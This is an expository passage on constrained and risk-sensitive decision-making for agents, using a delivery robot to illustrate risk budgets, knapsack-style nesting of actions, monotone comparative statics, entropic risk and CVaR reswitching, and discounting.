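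Ramirez and colleagues tested a similar method while training a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They then let the weight adjust itself during training and used the same 20 numbers to set how fast it adjusted. Fifteen brought the average to the target with an accuracy of 84%, while the fixed weight that came closest to the target gave an accuracy of 74%. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

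The experiment is good evidence that a limit is easier to set than a weight, but it doesn't show that a limit is always easy to enforce. In the paper's example with sines and cosines, where no fixed weight works, the simplest version of the self-adjusting method also fails to converge. It needs an extra term to damp its oscillations.

### Whether an agent should mix

At a budget of 5%, mixing speeds earns the robot 9, while the best single speed earns 8.5. Mixing also uses the full budget at every level up to 7%, and it is easier to compute. A linear program finds the best policy when the agent may randomise, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

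*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) nevertheless argues for deterministic policies because they are predictable and easy to implement, and they help several agents coordinate. Few passengers, for example, would want a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. McMahan's algorithm avoids the computational obstacle by finding a deterministic policy within the budget whose reward is slightly below the best. The owner chooses how close to the best the reward must be, and the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision. The method does not extend to a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, for which even approximation is provably hard.

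The other objection to mixing is that an owner who sets an average budget of 5% gets the 7% policy on half of the deliveries. How serious this is depends partly on when the robot tosses its coin. If it tosses before every delivery, a thousand deliveries bring about 50 accidents, and a pedestrian who doesn't know the result of the toss faces a 5% risk, both the same as with brisk driving. If it tosses only once, when it enters service, it will have either about 30 or about 70 accidents per thousand deliveries. The expected number is still 50, but no owner gets a robot with a 5% risk. Luo and Pappas use both kinds of randomisation in their proofs, since an agent can achieve the same expected totals with either. An owner who has only one robot is much better off if it tosses before every delivery.

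Even a fresh toss is unacceptable if no single delivery may carry a 7% risk, for example because a regulator caps the risk of each trip. The owner then has to forbid mixing and accept a lower reward. The loss is often small in a problem with many states. The best policy randomises in at most one state, so the agent can fall back to the corner just below its budget, which differs from the best policy only in that state. For the sensor, this means waiting at most one step longer before transmitting. The loss can be large for a robot with only a few speeds. With a budget just below 3%, the robot earns 4 by driving slowly but could earn almost 8 by mixing.

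### Limits on each run

Forbidding the coin toss caps the risk the robot takes on each delivery, but not the harm that results. A deterministic policy can still do far more damage on some runs than on others, because the surroundings vary.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured the cost of the worst runs under five standard training methods that limit average cost. A simulated robot navigated among hazards with a cost budget of 25 per run. The trained robots did not randomise their actions during the tests, but the course layout changed between runs. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so high costs in their worst runs are to be expected. But one method stayed within the budget on one task, with an average cost of 19, and its worst tenth of runs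 still averaged 139.

An owner could apply the budget to the worst tenth of runs instead of the average. On a navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter limits, some of which targeted the worst runs directly. As the limits tightened, reward fell almost to zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130. Results were much better on four tasks where simulated walking and running robots had to obey a speed limit. On three of these, one method kept the worst tenth within budget in every training run.

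The paper suggests that the worst runs can be controlled only where the agent can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. Such runs were common in the speed-limit tasks and rare or absent in navigation. The evidence is suggestive at best, because at least one method succeeded in every speed-limit task and none succeeded in any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result. Still, an owner who tightens a limit on the worst runs may get an agent that stops doing its job and is still not safe.

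A limit that must hold in every run is stricter still. McMahan distinguishes an *almost-sure* limit, which applies to the total cost at the end of a run, from an *anytime* limit, which applies to the running total at every step. The two differ when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. The car may have enough fuel for the whole journey, counting what it picks up on the way, but run out before it reaches the filling station.

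A limit on each run also changes what the agent must track. Under a limit on average cost, the best policy depends only on the current state. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) considers agents that must stop once their costs in a run exceed the budget, and shows that their best action can also depend on how much of the budget is left. If a robot may have at most two scrapes per trip, it might take a narrow alley when it has had none and go the long way round when it has had two. Its choice at the same junction could therefore change even though nobody had changed the limit.

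## Why single actions can appear and disappear as the budget grows

Suppose the delivery robot can use any combination of three shortcuts. Shortcut a runs through a shopping arcade, saves 3 minutes and causes an average of one accident per thousand deliveries. Shortcut b goes down a flight of steps, saves 5 minutes and causes two accidents. Shortcut c follows a rough track, saves 7 minutes and causes three. When the robot combines shortcuts, the minutes saved and the accidents both add up. The risk budget is the highest average number of accidents per thousand deliveries that the owner will accept, and the robot must follow the same plan on every delivery.

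Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after the task of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. There are only eight combinations of shortcuts, so one can find the best for each budget by hand.

| Budget | Best combination | Minutes saved | Best nested plan | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 3 | a | 3 |
| 2 | b | 5 | a | 3 |
| 3 | a, b | 8 | a, b | 8 |
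| 4 | a, c | 10 | a, b | 8 |
| 5 | b, c | 12 | a, b | 8 |
| 6 | a, b, c | 15 | a, b, c | 15 |
| All six | | 53 | | 45 |

Total risk and total minutes rise at every step, as they should for an ideal agent. But the robot uses shortcut a at budgets of 1, 3, 4 and 6, and not at 2 or 5. Returning to a dropped choice at a higher setting is an example of reswitching.

Shortcut a saves the most time per accident, at 3 minutes, compared with 2.5 for b and about 2.3 for c. The robot still drops a at budgets of 2 and 5 because using it would leave part of the budget unused. At a budget of 2, a leaves room for one more accident, which is too little for b or c, while b alone fills the budget. At a budget of 5, b and c together fill the budget, while a and c leave one unit unused.

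The robot is still choosing consistently, because it ranks combinations of shortcuts by the minutes they save, and that ranking never changes. If a shortcut disappears after the owner raises the budget, the robot is therefore not necessarily faulty.

### The price of nesting

An owner may still want nested permissions, under which no shortcut disappears as the budget rises. An inspector could then approve each shortcut once, at the level where it first appears. The best nested plan in the table saves 45 minutes over the six levels, which is 8 minutes (15%) less than the 53 saved if the robot chooses afresh at each level.

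*Approximation Algorithms for the Incremental Knapsack Problem via Disjunctive Programming* (Bienstock, Sethuraman and Ye, 2013) studies the same problem for a knapsack that grows over time and from which nothing may be removed. Its time periods correspond to budget levels. The paper shows that finding the best nested plan is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient method finds it exactly in every case unless P = NP. However, *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to The Incremental Knapsack Problem* (Aouad and Segev, 2020) gives a polynomial-time method that comes as close to the best plan as the user wants.

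A simple plan shows how large the price can be. The robot takes the best combination for one level, uses it at that level and all looser ones, and uses no shortcuts at stricter levels. Suppose there are T levels, and the best plan of this sort saves M minutes in total. The best combination for level t would be in use at T − t + 1 levels, so it can save at most M/(T − t + 1) minutes at each. Adding up the levels gives

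$$\text{total of the separate optima}\ \le\ M\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T\right).$$

*Approximating the Incremental Knapsack Problem* (Della Croce, Pferschy and Scatamacchia, 2018) uses this argument and generalises it to levels of unequal importance. With six levels, the bracket is 2.45, so some nested plan always keeps at least 41% of the total.

That guarantee cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose three other shortcuts carry risks of 4, 5 and 6 and save 2, 3 and 6 minutes, and the owner offers budgets of 4, 5 and 6. Any two shortcuts together would exceed even the largest budget. Choosing afresh at each budget saves 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 minutes across the three budgets. A nested plan has to keep any shortcut it picks as the budget grows, so it can use only one. Whichever it picks, it saves 6 minutes in total, either 2 minutes at all three budgets, 3 minutes at two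 of them, or 6 minutes at one.

The total over all budget levels matters less to someone who only ever uses one of them. At a budget of 2, the nested plan in the table saves 3 minutes, which is 60% of the best possible 5. Research on incremental maximisation measures a nested plan by this percentage at its worst level, and the percentage that can be guaranteed depends on the actions.

| Actions | Share of the best value that some nested plan always keeps at every level | Limit on that share in the hardest known cases |
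|---|---|---|
| Equal risks, values that add up | 100% | 100% |
| Equal risks, diminishing returns | 73% | 80% |
| Equal risks, no extra value from combining actions | 38% | 45% |
| Unequal risks, values that add up, every action fits the smallest budget | 50% | 50% |
| Unequal risks, values that add up, some actions exceed the smallest budget | no guarantee | close to 0% |

When risks are equal and values add up, the robot can add actions in order of value. With diminishing returns, this method can miss the best set of actions. Suppose the robot can choose among three delivery rounds of equal risk: x reaches customers 2 to 5, y reaches customers 1 to 3, and z reaches customers 4 to 6. If the risk budget allows one round, x is best because it reaches four customers. If the budget allows two, the best choice is y and z, which together reach all six, so the robot no longer chooses x. A nested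 plan that starts with x must keep it when adding a second round, and so reaches only five customers.

Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026) proved the 73% guarantee in *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, where they call the loss the "price of incrementality". The usual greedy rule, which adds whichever action brings the largest gain, guarantees only 63%, but the 73% method requires the best combination at every level in advance, which can take very long to compute. Bernstein, Disser and Groß (2017), in *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization*, proved the 38% guarantee for a much wider class of problems. Disser, Klimm and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Maximization via Continuization*, raised it to 56% on average by choosing the nested plan at random.

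In *Fractionally Subadditive Maximization under an Incremental Knapsack Constraint*, Disser, Klimm and colleagues (2021) explain why the guarantee can disappear altogether. Suppose one shortcut has a risk of 1 and saves 1 minute, while another has a risk of 100 and saves 100 minutes. A nested plan that uses the first shortcut at a budget of 1 must keep it at a budget of 100, which leaves no room for the second, so it still saves only 1 minute. If the plan leaves out the first shortcut, it saves nothing at a budget of 1. Actions that are valuable only together, such as opening a gate and driving through it, cause the same problem.

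An owner can reduce the loss by replacing strict nesting with a fixed priority list, which the robot works down, skipping whatever doesn't fit the budget. Disser, Klimm and colleagues (2013), in *Packing a Knapsack of Unknown Capacity*, proved that when the values of actions add together, some list achieves at least half of the best possible value at every budget, however unequal the risks. Their method puts the three original shortcuts in the order b, a, c. The robot then uses a at a budget of 1, b at 2, both from 3 to 5, and all three at 6. It saves 47 minutes in total across the six budgets, and a drops out only once.

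The owner can also choose which budget levels to offer. At budgets of 1, 3 and 6, the best combinations are a, then a and b, then all three. These are already nested, so an owner who offers only these levels loses nothing by requiring nesting.

### Using a shortcut on some deliveries

If the robot can use a shortcut on some deliveries and not others, shortcuts no longer appear and disappear as the budget grows. The robot adds them in order of minutes saved per accident, first a, then b, then c. Della Croce and colleagues note that when items can be divided, filling the knapsack in this order is best at every capacity.

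At a budget of 2, for example, the robot uses shortcut a on every delivery and shortcut b on half of them. This saves an average of 5.5 minutes, compared with 5 for b alone. At a budget of 4, it always uses a and b and uses c on a third of deliveries, saving an average of 10⅓ minutes. These averages add up to 54.5 minutes over the six budget levels, compared with 53 if the robot had to use each shortcut on every delivery or not at all. The share of deliveries that use each shortcut never falls as the budget rises.

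Even the individual deliveries can be nested if the robot draws a number between 0 and 1 for each one and uses b whenever the number is below b's share. Raising the budget from 2 to 2.5 raises that share from 0.5 to 0.75. A delivery with a draw of 0.4 then uses b at both budgets, and one with a draw of 0.6 uses it only at the higher budget, so no delivery loses a shortcut.

As with mixing speeds, some deliveries then exceed the budget. If the owner doesn't allow that, the agent has to take each shortcut fully or not at all, and the owner has to accept either irregular behaviour or the drawbacks of nesting.

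### When the best choice is guaranteed to grow

Monotone comparative statics is the area of economics that studies general conditions under which the best choice never moves down when a parameter rises. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, trace its two basic conditions to work by Donald Topkis in 1978. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, gave versions that depend only on how an agent ranks its choices, and showed that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

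Supermodularity means that using one action never makes another less valuable. If f(S) is the value of a set of actions S, then for any two sets

$$f(S\cup T)+f(S\cap T)\ \ge\ f(S)+f(T).$$

The three shortcuts meet this condition because their minutes add up, so the two sides are always equal. The delivery rounds violate it because rounds x and y overlap, reaching four and three customers separately but only five together.

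Single crossing means that if adding actions is worthwhile at a low setting, it is still worthwhile at a higher one. The shortcuts meet this condition too, because the minutes they save don't depend on the budget. Amir and Rietzke explain that single crossing ensures a higher setting directly favours more of each action, and supermodularity ensures that these increases reinforce one another.

A budget also changes which combinations the robot may use, so it has to meet a further condition, the strong set order. If you take any combination allowed at the smaller budget and any allowed at the larger one, the two combined must fit the larger budget, and whatever they have in common must fit the smaller. The shortcuts fail this test because a fits a budget of 1 and b fits a budget of 2, but together they need 3. *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* (Quah, 2007) develops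 new results for problems of this kind, including a shopper's ordinary budget.

A penalty weight avoids this difficulty with the shortcuts because it changes the value of each combination but not which ones the robot may use. With a weight of λ minutes per accident, the robot uses every shortcut that saves more than λ minutes per accident. As the weight falls, it adds a at 3, b at 2.5 and c at about 2.3, and keeps all of them. With the overlapping rounds, however, the robot can drop an action even under a penalty weight. If the penalty is 3 customers per round, it chooses x alone, but if the penalty falls to 1, it chooses y and z instead.

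Quah's solution for budgets is to let the agent transfer part of an action from one combination to another. At a budget of 1, the robot could use shortcut *a* on every delivery or shortcut *b* on half of them. Using *a* saves 3 minutes and half of *b* saves 2.5, so *a* is better. At a budget of 2, the robot can make the same exchange by replacing half of its use of *b* with *a*. This raises the minutes saved from 5 to 5.5, so the robot should not drop *a*.

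In return, the value must be concave as well as supermodular, so using more of the actions must not bring increasing returns. Quah shows that these conditions together ensure that the best amount of every action never falls as an ordinary budget grows. Values that add up across actions, with constant or diminishing returns to each, always meet both conditions. The shortcuts therefore meet them if the robot can use shortcuts on some deliveries, but not if it must use them on all or none.

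An owner who compares only two settings can rely on a weaker assumption. Amir and Rietzke prove that the objectives at the two settings need not be supermodular, as long as some objective between them is. For example, one setting might penalise risky actions and the other reward them, while an objective between them does neither. But the result still requires the allowed choices to follow the strong set order, so it does not help with the shortcuts.

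The guarantee also holds when changing behaviour has a cost, for instance because the robot has to learn a new route. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, assume only that cancelling all the increases in a planned change, or all the decreases, never raises its cost. With a slightly stronger assumption about costs, they show that the long-run response to a new setting is at least as large as the immediate one, so a robot that changes little on the first day may change more later.

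For decisions made in sequence, *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) gives conditions under which the best action rises with the agent's state. The conditions require rewards, transition probabilities and the sets of allowed actions to satisfy forms of supermodularity. If the state includes the remaining risk budget, the sets of allowed actions can fail this requirement, because two actions can each fit within the budget but exceed it together.

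### Actions that replace one another

In consumer theory, an inferior good is one that people buy less of as their income rises. For example, someone might take the bus on a low income and switch to taxis on a higher one. A good is normal if a rise in income never lowers demand for it. A risk budget works like income, and an action's risk works like a good's price. Shortcut a is an inferior good when the budget rises from 1 to 2.

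When actions are alternatives, randomising between them does not prevent one from being used less as the budget grows. Each delivery has only one speed, so a robot that mixes speeds has to use medium speed less as it drives fast more. Similarly, people would still take fewer bus rides as their income rose even if they could buy half a ride, because taxis do the same job.

The same robot's behaviour follows a clearer pattern if the owner tracks its speed instead of asking whether it drives at medium speed. If it must use one speed throughout and faster driving is always riskier, a larger budget only adds faster speeds to those allowed. The strong set order then holds, and Dekel and colleagues note that any objective is supermodular when the choice is a single number. The robot's speed therefore never falls as its budget rises. An owner who wants predictable behaviour may do better to specify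 a quantity such as maximum speed than a list of separate actions.

Whether something is a normal good can also depend on the agent's attitude to risk. In a supplement to the 2007 paper, Quah considers an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. If the investor becomes less risk-averse as their wealth rises, they buy more of the risky asset.

### One budget for two kinds of harm

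So far, every accident has counted equally. Suppose accidents in the arcade injure pedestrians, while those on the steps and the rough track only damage parcels. If the robot must use whole shortcuts, raising the budget from 1 to 2 reduces injuries from one per thousand deliveries to none, but increases damaged parcels from none to two per thousand.

Lowering the budget is more worrying, because it can increase the worse kind of harm even while total harm falls as the owner intended. If an owner cuts the budget from 2 to 1, perhaps after complaints about broken parcels, the robot goes from injuring no pedestrians to injuring one per thousand deliveries.

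The owner could make injuries count for more. If one injury counts as much as ten damaged parcels, the robot avoids the arcade at every budget below 15. But the budget still doesn't cap injuries, and an owner who raises it to 15 to allow more parcel damage will also allow the robot into the arcade.

Separate limits solve this problem. Bernstein and colleagues describe the corresponding multi-dimensional knapsack, in which each item has several sizes and the knapsack has a capacity for each size. With an injury limit of zero, the robot stays out of the arcade no matter how many damaged parcels the owner accepts.

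Raising one limit while the others stay fixed also never lowers the kind of harm that limit covers, provided the robot breaks ties consistently. The proof is the same as for a single budget.

The guarantee does not hold when one control raises several limits at once. Suppose the arcade also damages one parcel per thousand deliveries. With both limits at 1, the robot uses the arcade. With both at 2, it takes the steps instead, because using both routes would damage three parcels. Injuries fall from one to none even though their limit has risen.

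Separate limits don't make individual actions predictable either. In the original example, with no injuries allowed, the robot takes the steps at a parcel limit of 2, switches to the track at 3, and uses both at 5.

When a budget is divided into separate limits, unused room under one cannot be used for the other. With a shared budget of 5, the robot uses b and c and saves 12 minutes. If the owner divides the budget into one injury and four damaged parcels, the robot's best option is a and c, which saves 10 minutes and leaves room for one more damaged parcel. Dividing a budget can never increase the minutes saved, because any plan that meets both limits also fits the shared budget. The loss is worth accepting if the owner would not trade an extra injury for fewer broken parcels, since a shared budget allows that trade.

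## Turning risk aversion up or down instead of a budget

A risk-aversion parameter is easier to add to an agent than a risk budget because it needs no cost signal, but it lacks a budget's guarantee. Making an agent more risk-averse can raise the chance of the worst outcome, even if the agent is ideal.

### Three ways to score an uncertain reward

Suppose a delivery route earns the robot a reward of 10 on 80% of days, 4 on 15% and 0 on 5%, for an average of 8.6. To act cautiously, the robot needs a score that drops below the average when the reward is uncertain.

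*Value at risk* at level α is the lowest reward for which the chance of earning that much or less is at least α. At a level of 10%, it is 4, because the chance of earning 0 is only 5% but the chance of earning 4 or less is 20%. It does not measure how bad the worst days are. If they brought a loss of 100 instead of a reward of 0, the value at risk would still be 4.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If half of the worst 10% of days earn 0 and the other half earn 4, the CVaR at 10% is 2. If the days that earn 0 lost 100 instead, it would fall to −48. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and lowering α makes the agent more cautious.

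The *entropic risk measure* uses every outcome but weights them unequally:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(R)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big].$$

When β is negative, the exponential is largest for low rewards, so bad days dominate the average. The logarithm and division then convert that average back into units of reward. The route scores 8.1 at β = −0.1, 5.2 at −0.5 and 2.9 at −1, and its score approaches 0, the worst possible reward, as β falls further. Near β = 0 the score is close to the ordinary average, and positive values make the agent risk-seeking. A more negative β therefore means more caution, the opposite of the sign convention in *R2L*.

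Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that β is hard to interpret and choose. One difficulty is that its effect depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward changes the agent's choices exactly as doubling β would, so an engineer who rescales the rewards also changes how cautious the agent is. Value at risk and CVaR don't have this problem, because their level is a share of outcomes.

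### Why the entropic measure makes planning easier

Agents usually plan with a Bellman recursion, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The agent can then plan backwards from the end of a run without comparing every possible policy. This works when the agent is maximizing its average total reward, because the reward earned so far adds the same amount to every option and so cannot change which is best.

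It also works for the entropic measure. If the robot has already earned r and will earn a further R, then e^(β(r+R)) equals e^(βr) times e^(βR). The past reward is a common factor, so it drops out of the comparison. For an action a in state s that leads to a random next state s′, the recursion is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta \max_{a'}Q(s',a')}\Big].$$

Marthe and colleagues cite proofs that no other measure except the ordinary average has a recursion of this kind. Under value at risk or CVaR, the best action generally depends on how much the agent has earned so far. The agent must therefore include this running total in the state, just as an agent with a limit on each run has to track its remaining budget. This usually makes exact planning impractical for large problems.

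### How more caution can bring back the worst outcome

Suppose the robot chooses between two routes. Route A earns 1 with probability 7/15 and 3 with probability 8/15. Route B earns 2 with probability 14/15, but with probability 1/15 the robot loses the parcel and earns 0.

| β | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Chance of losing the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 1.87 | A | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.82 | 1.78 | A | 0 |
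| −1 | 1.62 | 1.65 | B | 1/15 |
| −2 | 1.37 | 1.24 | A | 0 |

A nearly risk-neutral robot takes route A because that route earns more on average. At moderate caution, it switches to route B, giving up some average earnings for a quarter of the variance. At high caution, its choice depends almost entirely on the worst-case earnings, which are 1 on A and 0 on B, so it returns to A. This is called reswitching. Lost parcels are probably what the owner cares about most, yet moving β from −0.5 to −1 to make the robot more careful raises the chance of losing one from zero to nearly 7%.

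The exact switching points come from writing y for e^β. The difference between the two expected exponentials is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta A}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta B}\big]=\frac{8y^3-14y^2+7y-1}{15}=\frac{(y-1)(2y-1)(4y-1)}{15}.$$

For negative β, the robot prefers A when this difference is negative. It therefore takes A when β is between −0.69 and 0 (y above ½), B when β is between −1.39 and −0.69 (y between ¼ and ½), and A again when β is below −1.39.

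The guarantee for budgets relied on a fixed ranking of policies, and changing β changes the ranking. Changing a penalty weight does too, but the weight always applies to the same quantity, so that quantity still moves in one direction as the weight rises. The entropic measure has no such quantity. Even the variance of the robot's earnings falls and then rises again as caution increases.

If rewards always followed a normal distribution, more caution could never increase their variance. The entropic score would equal the average reward plus β/2 times the variance, so β would act as a penalty weight on variance.

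Switching to CVaR doesn't solve the problem. With the same two routes, a robot that maximises CVaR takes A at levels above 80%, B between about 13% and 80%, and A again below 13%.

### When a rejected choice stays rejected

Reswitching cannot happen if one of the two options is certain. The entropic score of a gamble never rises as caution increases, while the score of a certain reward stays the same, so once the robot prefers the certain reward, it will prefer it at every more cautious setting. The economist John Pratt proved the general result in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964): one person is at least as risk-averse as another at every level of wealth exactly when the first values every gamble no higher than the second does. The same argument works for CVaR, since the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is never higher than the average of the worst 20%.

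If both options are uncertain, the owner can compare their chances of paying no more than x, for each reward x. Between 0 and 1, route B's chance of paying so little is higher by 1/15, which favours A. Between 1 and 2, A's chance is higher by 6/15, which favours B. Between 2 and 3, B's chance is higher by 8/15, which favours A again. The robot prefers A whenever

$$1-6y+8y^2>0,$$

where the coefficients are these three differences in fifteenths, with a minus sign where B has the advantage. As caution rises, y shrinks and the terms for higher rewards lose weight. At y = 1 the last term decides the matter, at y = 0.4 the middle one does, and near y = 0 only the first is left.

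The advantage passes from one route to the other twice, so the robot's preference can change twice. If the advantage passes only once, the preference can change at most once, and the robot can't return to a route it has given up. This condition, known as single crossing of the two distributions, rules out reswitching under all three measures. A choice between a gamble and a certain reward meets the condition, because the gamble is more likely to pay less than the certain amount and less likely to pay no more than any higher amount.

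In 1981 the economist Stephen Ross showed that Pratt's comparison can also fail when an agent faces a background risk it cannot remove. Suppose a robot earns 0 on bad days and 4 on good days, with equal chances, and on good days it also wins or loses 2 on a coin toss. An insurer offers to remove the coin toss for a fee that the robot pays every day. The robot would pay up to 0.08 at β = −0.1 and up to 0.13 at β = −0.5, but only up to 0.05 at β = −1. At β = −1 it cares almost only about bad days, when it pays the fee but has no coin toss to insure. If the fee is 0.1, the robot buys insurance at β = −0.5 but not at −0.1 or −1.

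This can happen because the coin is tossed only on good days. If the toss were independent of the kind of day, the entropic scores of the two risks would add up, and more caution would always make the robot willing to pay more.

Ross proposed a stricter definition of "more risk-averse" that does guarantee a higher payment. It requires the change in risk aversion to multiply the curvature of the agent's utility function at every reward level by at least as much as it multiplies the slope at any level. Changing β from −0.5 to −1 meets this condition only if all possible rewards lie within about 1.4 units of each other. The insurance example doesn't meet it because its rewards span 6 units.

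### How often the best policy changes

Marthe and colleagues studied how the best policy changes as β varies, in problems with finitely many states, actions and steps. It changes at only finitely many values of β, called breakpoints, and stays the same between them. The same policy can be optimal on several separate intervals, so it can disappear and return, as route A does. If the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn from continuous distributions, the policies on either side of a breakpoint almost surely differ in only one state at one time, much like neighbouring corners of the Pareto front.

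Two policies whose total rewards can take n different values tie at no more than n − 1 values of β. The two routes have four possible rewards between them, so they can tie at no more than three. The equation has exactly three solutions, but y = 1 is a solution only because every exponential equals 1 at β = 0. That leaves two actual switches, the most that four rewards allow.

In principle there could be an enormous number of breakpoints, since the number might grow with the number of pairs of policies. Marthe and colleagues generated random problems with one decision and counted breakpoints for β between −15 and 15. With 10 possible rewards, the average rose from 1.25 to 2.36 as the number of actions grew from 5 to 50. With 10 actions, it rose from 1.42 to 2.05 as the number of rewards grew from 5 to 50. Reswitching needs at least two breakpoints, so these averages suggest it is not usual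 in such problems. Problems with many steps can have more breakpoints. In a task where a shop decides how much stock to order over 10 periods, 20 policies were each optimal at some level of caution.

An owner can also check how far β may move before a choice could change. For a single decision, the owner divides the gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions by the range of possible rewards. Marthe and colleagues prove that the best action stays the same as long as β changes by no more than that fraction of its current value. With the two routes at β = −2, the gap is 0.13 and the range is 3, so route A is guaranteed to remain the best choice from about −2.09 to −1.91. The guarantee is conservative, since the robot keeps to route A until β reaches −1.39.

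The algorithm uses this bound to skip ranges of β where the policy cannot change. In one example, it needed 22 evaluations to find a breakpoint that a plain grid would have found with 800. Once the owner has the full list of policies, they can measure each one on whatever matters to them, such as the chance of a very low profit, and choose the best instead of guessing a good β.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

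Under CVaR, an agent can also change its plan during a run, even if its risk setting stays the same. Suppose a trip has two legs. The first earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. On the second, the agent can take a guaranteed 4 or toss a coin for 0 or 10. It maximizes CVaR at a level of 50%.

Before setting out, the robot should plan to toss the coin. If it always takes the certain 4, its total is 4 or 14, and the worst half of outcomes averages 4. If it always tosses, the totals 0, 10, 10 and 20 are equally likely, and the worst half averages 5. But if the first leg earns 0 and the robot then applies the same measure to the rest of the trip, it abandons its plan and prefers the certain 4, because the worst half of the coin toss is 0.

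At the start, the worst half of outcomes included every trip with a bad first leg, so the robot averaged everything that could follow one. Once the bad first leg has happened, it averages only the worst half of what remains. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) define time consistency as the requirement that a policy optimal at the start remain optimal at every later decision. CVaR lacks this property, but the entropic measure has it when there is no discounting. A CVaR agent that replans along the way may therefore depart from the plan an inspector approved.

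One remedy is to make the agent keep pursuing its original goal. Moghimi and colleagues add the running total of rewards to the state, so the agent can always take into account how the rest of the run will affect the final result. After a bad start, it may then take a gamble that looks reckless to someone who sees only the second leg.

The other remedy is a nested risk measure, which applies CVaR at each step to the value of the next step. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, choose nested measures because they are time-consistent. A robot using this measure takes the certain 4 and never has to revise its plan, but the CVaR of its whole trip is 4 when it could have been 5. Its caution also compounds, since the worst half of the worst half is the worst quarter. Over ten steps at a level of 50%, the agent is in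 effect planning for about the worst one in a thousand runs.

In the shop task, Marthe and colleagues found that the nested method made low profits more likely than having no risk aversion did. The chance that total profit would be no more than a quarter of the best achievable average was 0.15% for the nested agent and 0.011% for a risk-neutral agent. It was 0.0013% for the best of the 20 entropic policies and 0.00006% for the best possible policy, which tracks its running total. With the threshold at half of the best average, the nested agent fell short in every run, compared with 0.6% of runs for the risk-neutral agent. The nested agent also had the lowest CVaR. This is only one task, but it shows that an owner who switches on a risk-averse method can get worse tail outcomes than one who leaves the agent risk-neutral.

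### How discounting weakens caution over time

Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, which has the same effect as reducing β to βγᵗ, so the agent's effective risk aversion fades towards zero as t grows. In *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove that the best action in a given state may change over time, but that some optimal policy stops changing after finitely many steps. If β is close enough to zero, an unchanging policy is optimal from the start and is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent.

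Suppose the robot chooses between routes A and B once a day, with β = −2 and γ = 0.9. Its effective β rises from −2 on the first day to −1.46 on the fourth, and it takes route A on all four days. On the fifth day the effective β reaches −1.31, and the robot switches to route B for a week. From the twelfth day on, the effective β is above −0.69, and the robot returns to route A. An owner who checked only the first few days would conclude that this robot never loses parcels. If the robot restarted its plan every morning, it would always take route A.

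Discounting also affects which risks a cautious agent accepts. In an example from Moghimi and colleagues, an agent on a grid chooses among six targets at different distances. With γ = 0.8, the risk-neutral agent chooses an even chance of 70 or 0. As it becomes more cautious, it prefers an even chance of 40 or 10 at β = −0.5, and a certain 20 at β = −1.5. With hyperbolic discounting, which penalises early delays heavily and later ones much less, the three choices are 40 or 0, then 70 or 20, then 40 or 30. The worst outcome improves with caution across these three levels under both kinds of discounting, but the discounting determines whether a cautious agent takes a safe reward nearby or travels further for a better one.

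Moghimi and colleagues show that in long runs, an agent can follow its risk preferences up to some horizon and then switch to a risk-neutral policy with little loss. This makes computation easier, but it also means a discounted risk-aversion parameter gives little protection against harm late in a run.

### Training agents that take risk aversion as an input

A trained agent adds errors of its own to these effects. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) trained a wheeled robot whose neural network takes the CVaR level as an input, so an owner can change the level without retraining, as with a budget-conditioned policy. Each training run used a randomly chosen level. The robot earned rewards for following waypoints and lost 10 for a collision. They tested it on 500 runs in 50 new layouts, with sensors that either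 covered only a narrow field ahead or took sparse readings all around.

| CVaR level | Collisions per run, narrow sensors | Reward, narrow sensors | Collisions per run, sparse sensors | Reward, sparse sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (risk-neutral) | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |

Collisions fell at every step towards caution with sparse sensors. With narrow sensors, they rose slightly at the most cautious level, but results varied so much between runs that this could easily be chance. The fall from 1.15 to 0.59 is too large to put down to chance. Raising the penalty for collisions worked less well with narrow sensors. When Choi and colleagues doubled it for a risk-neutral agent, collisions fell only from 1.60 to 1.58 per run.

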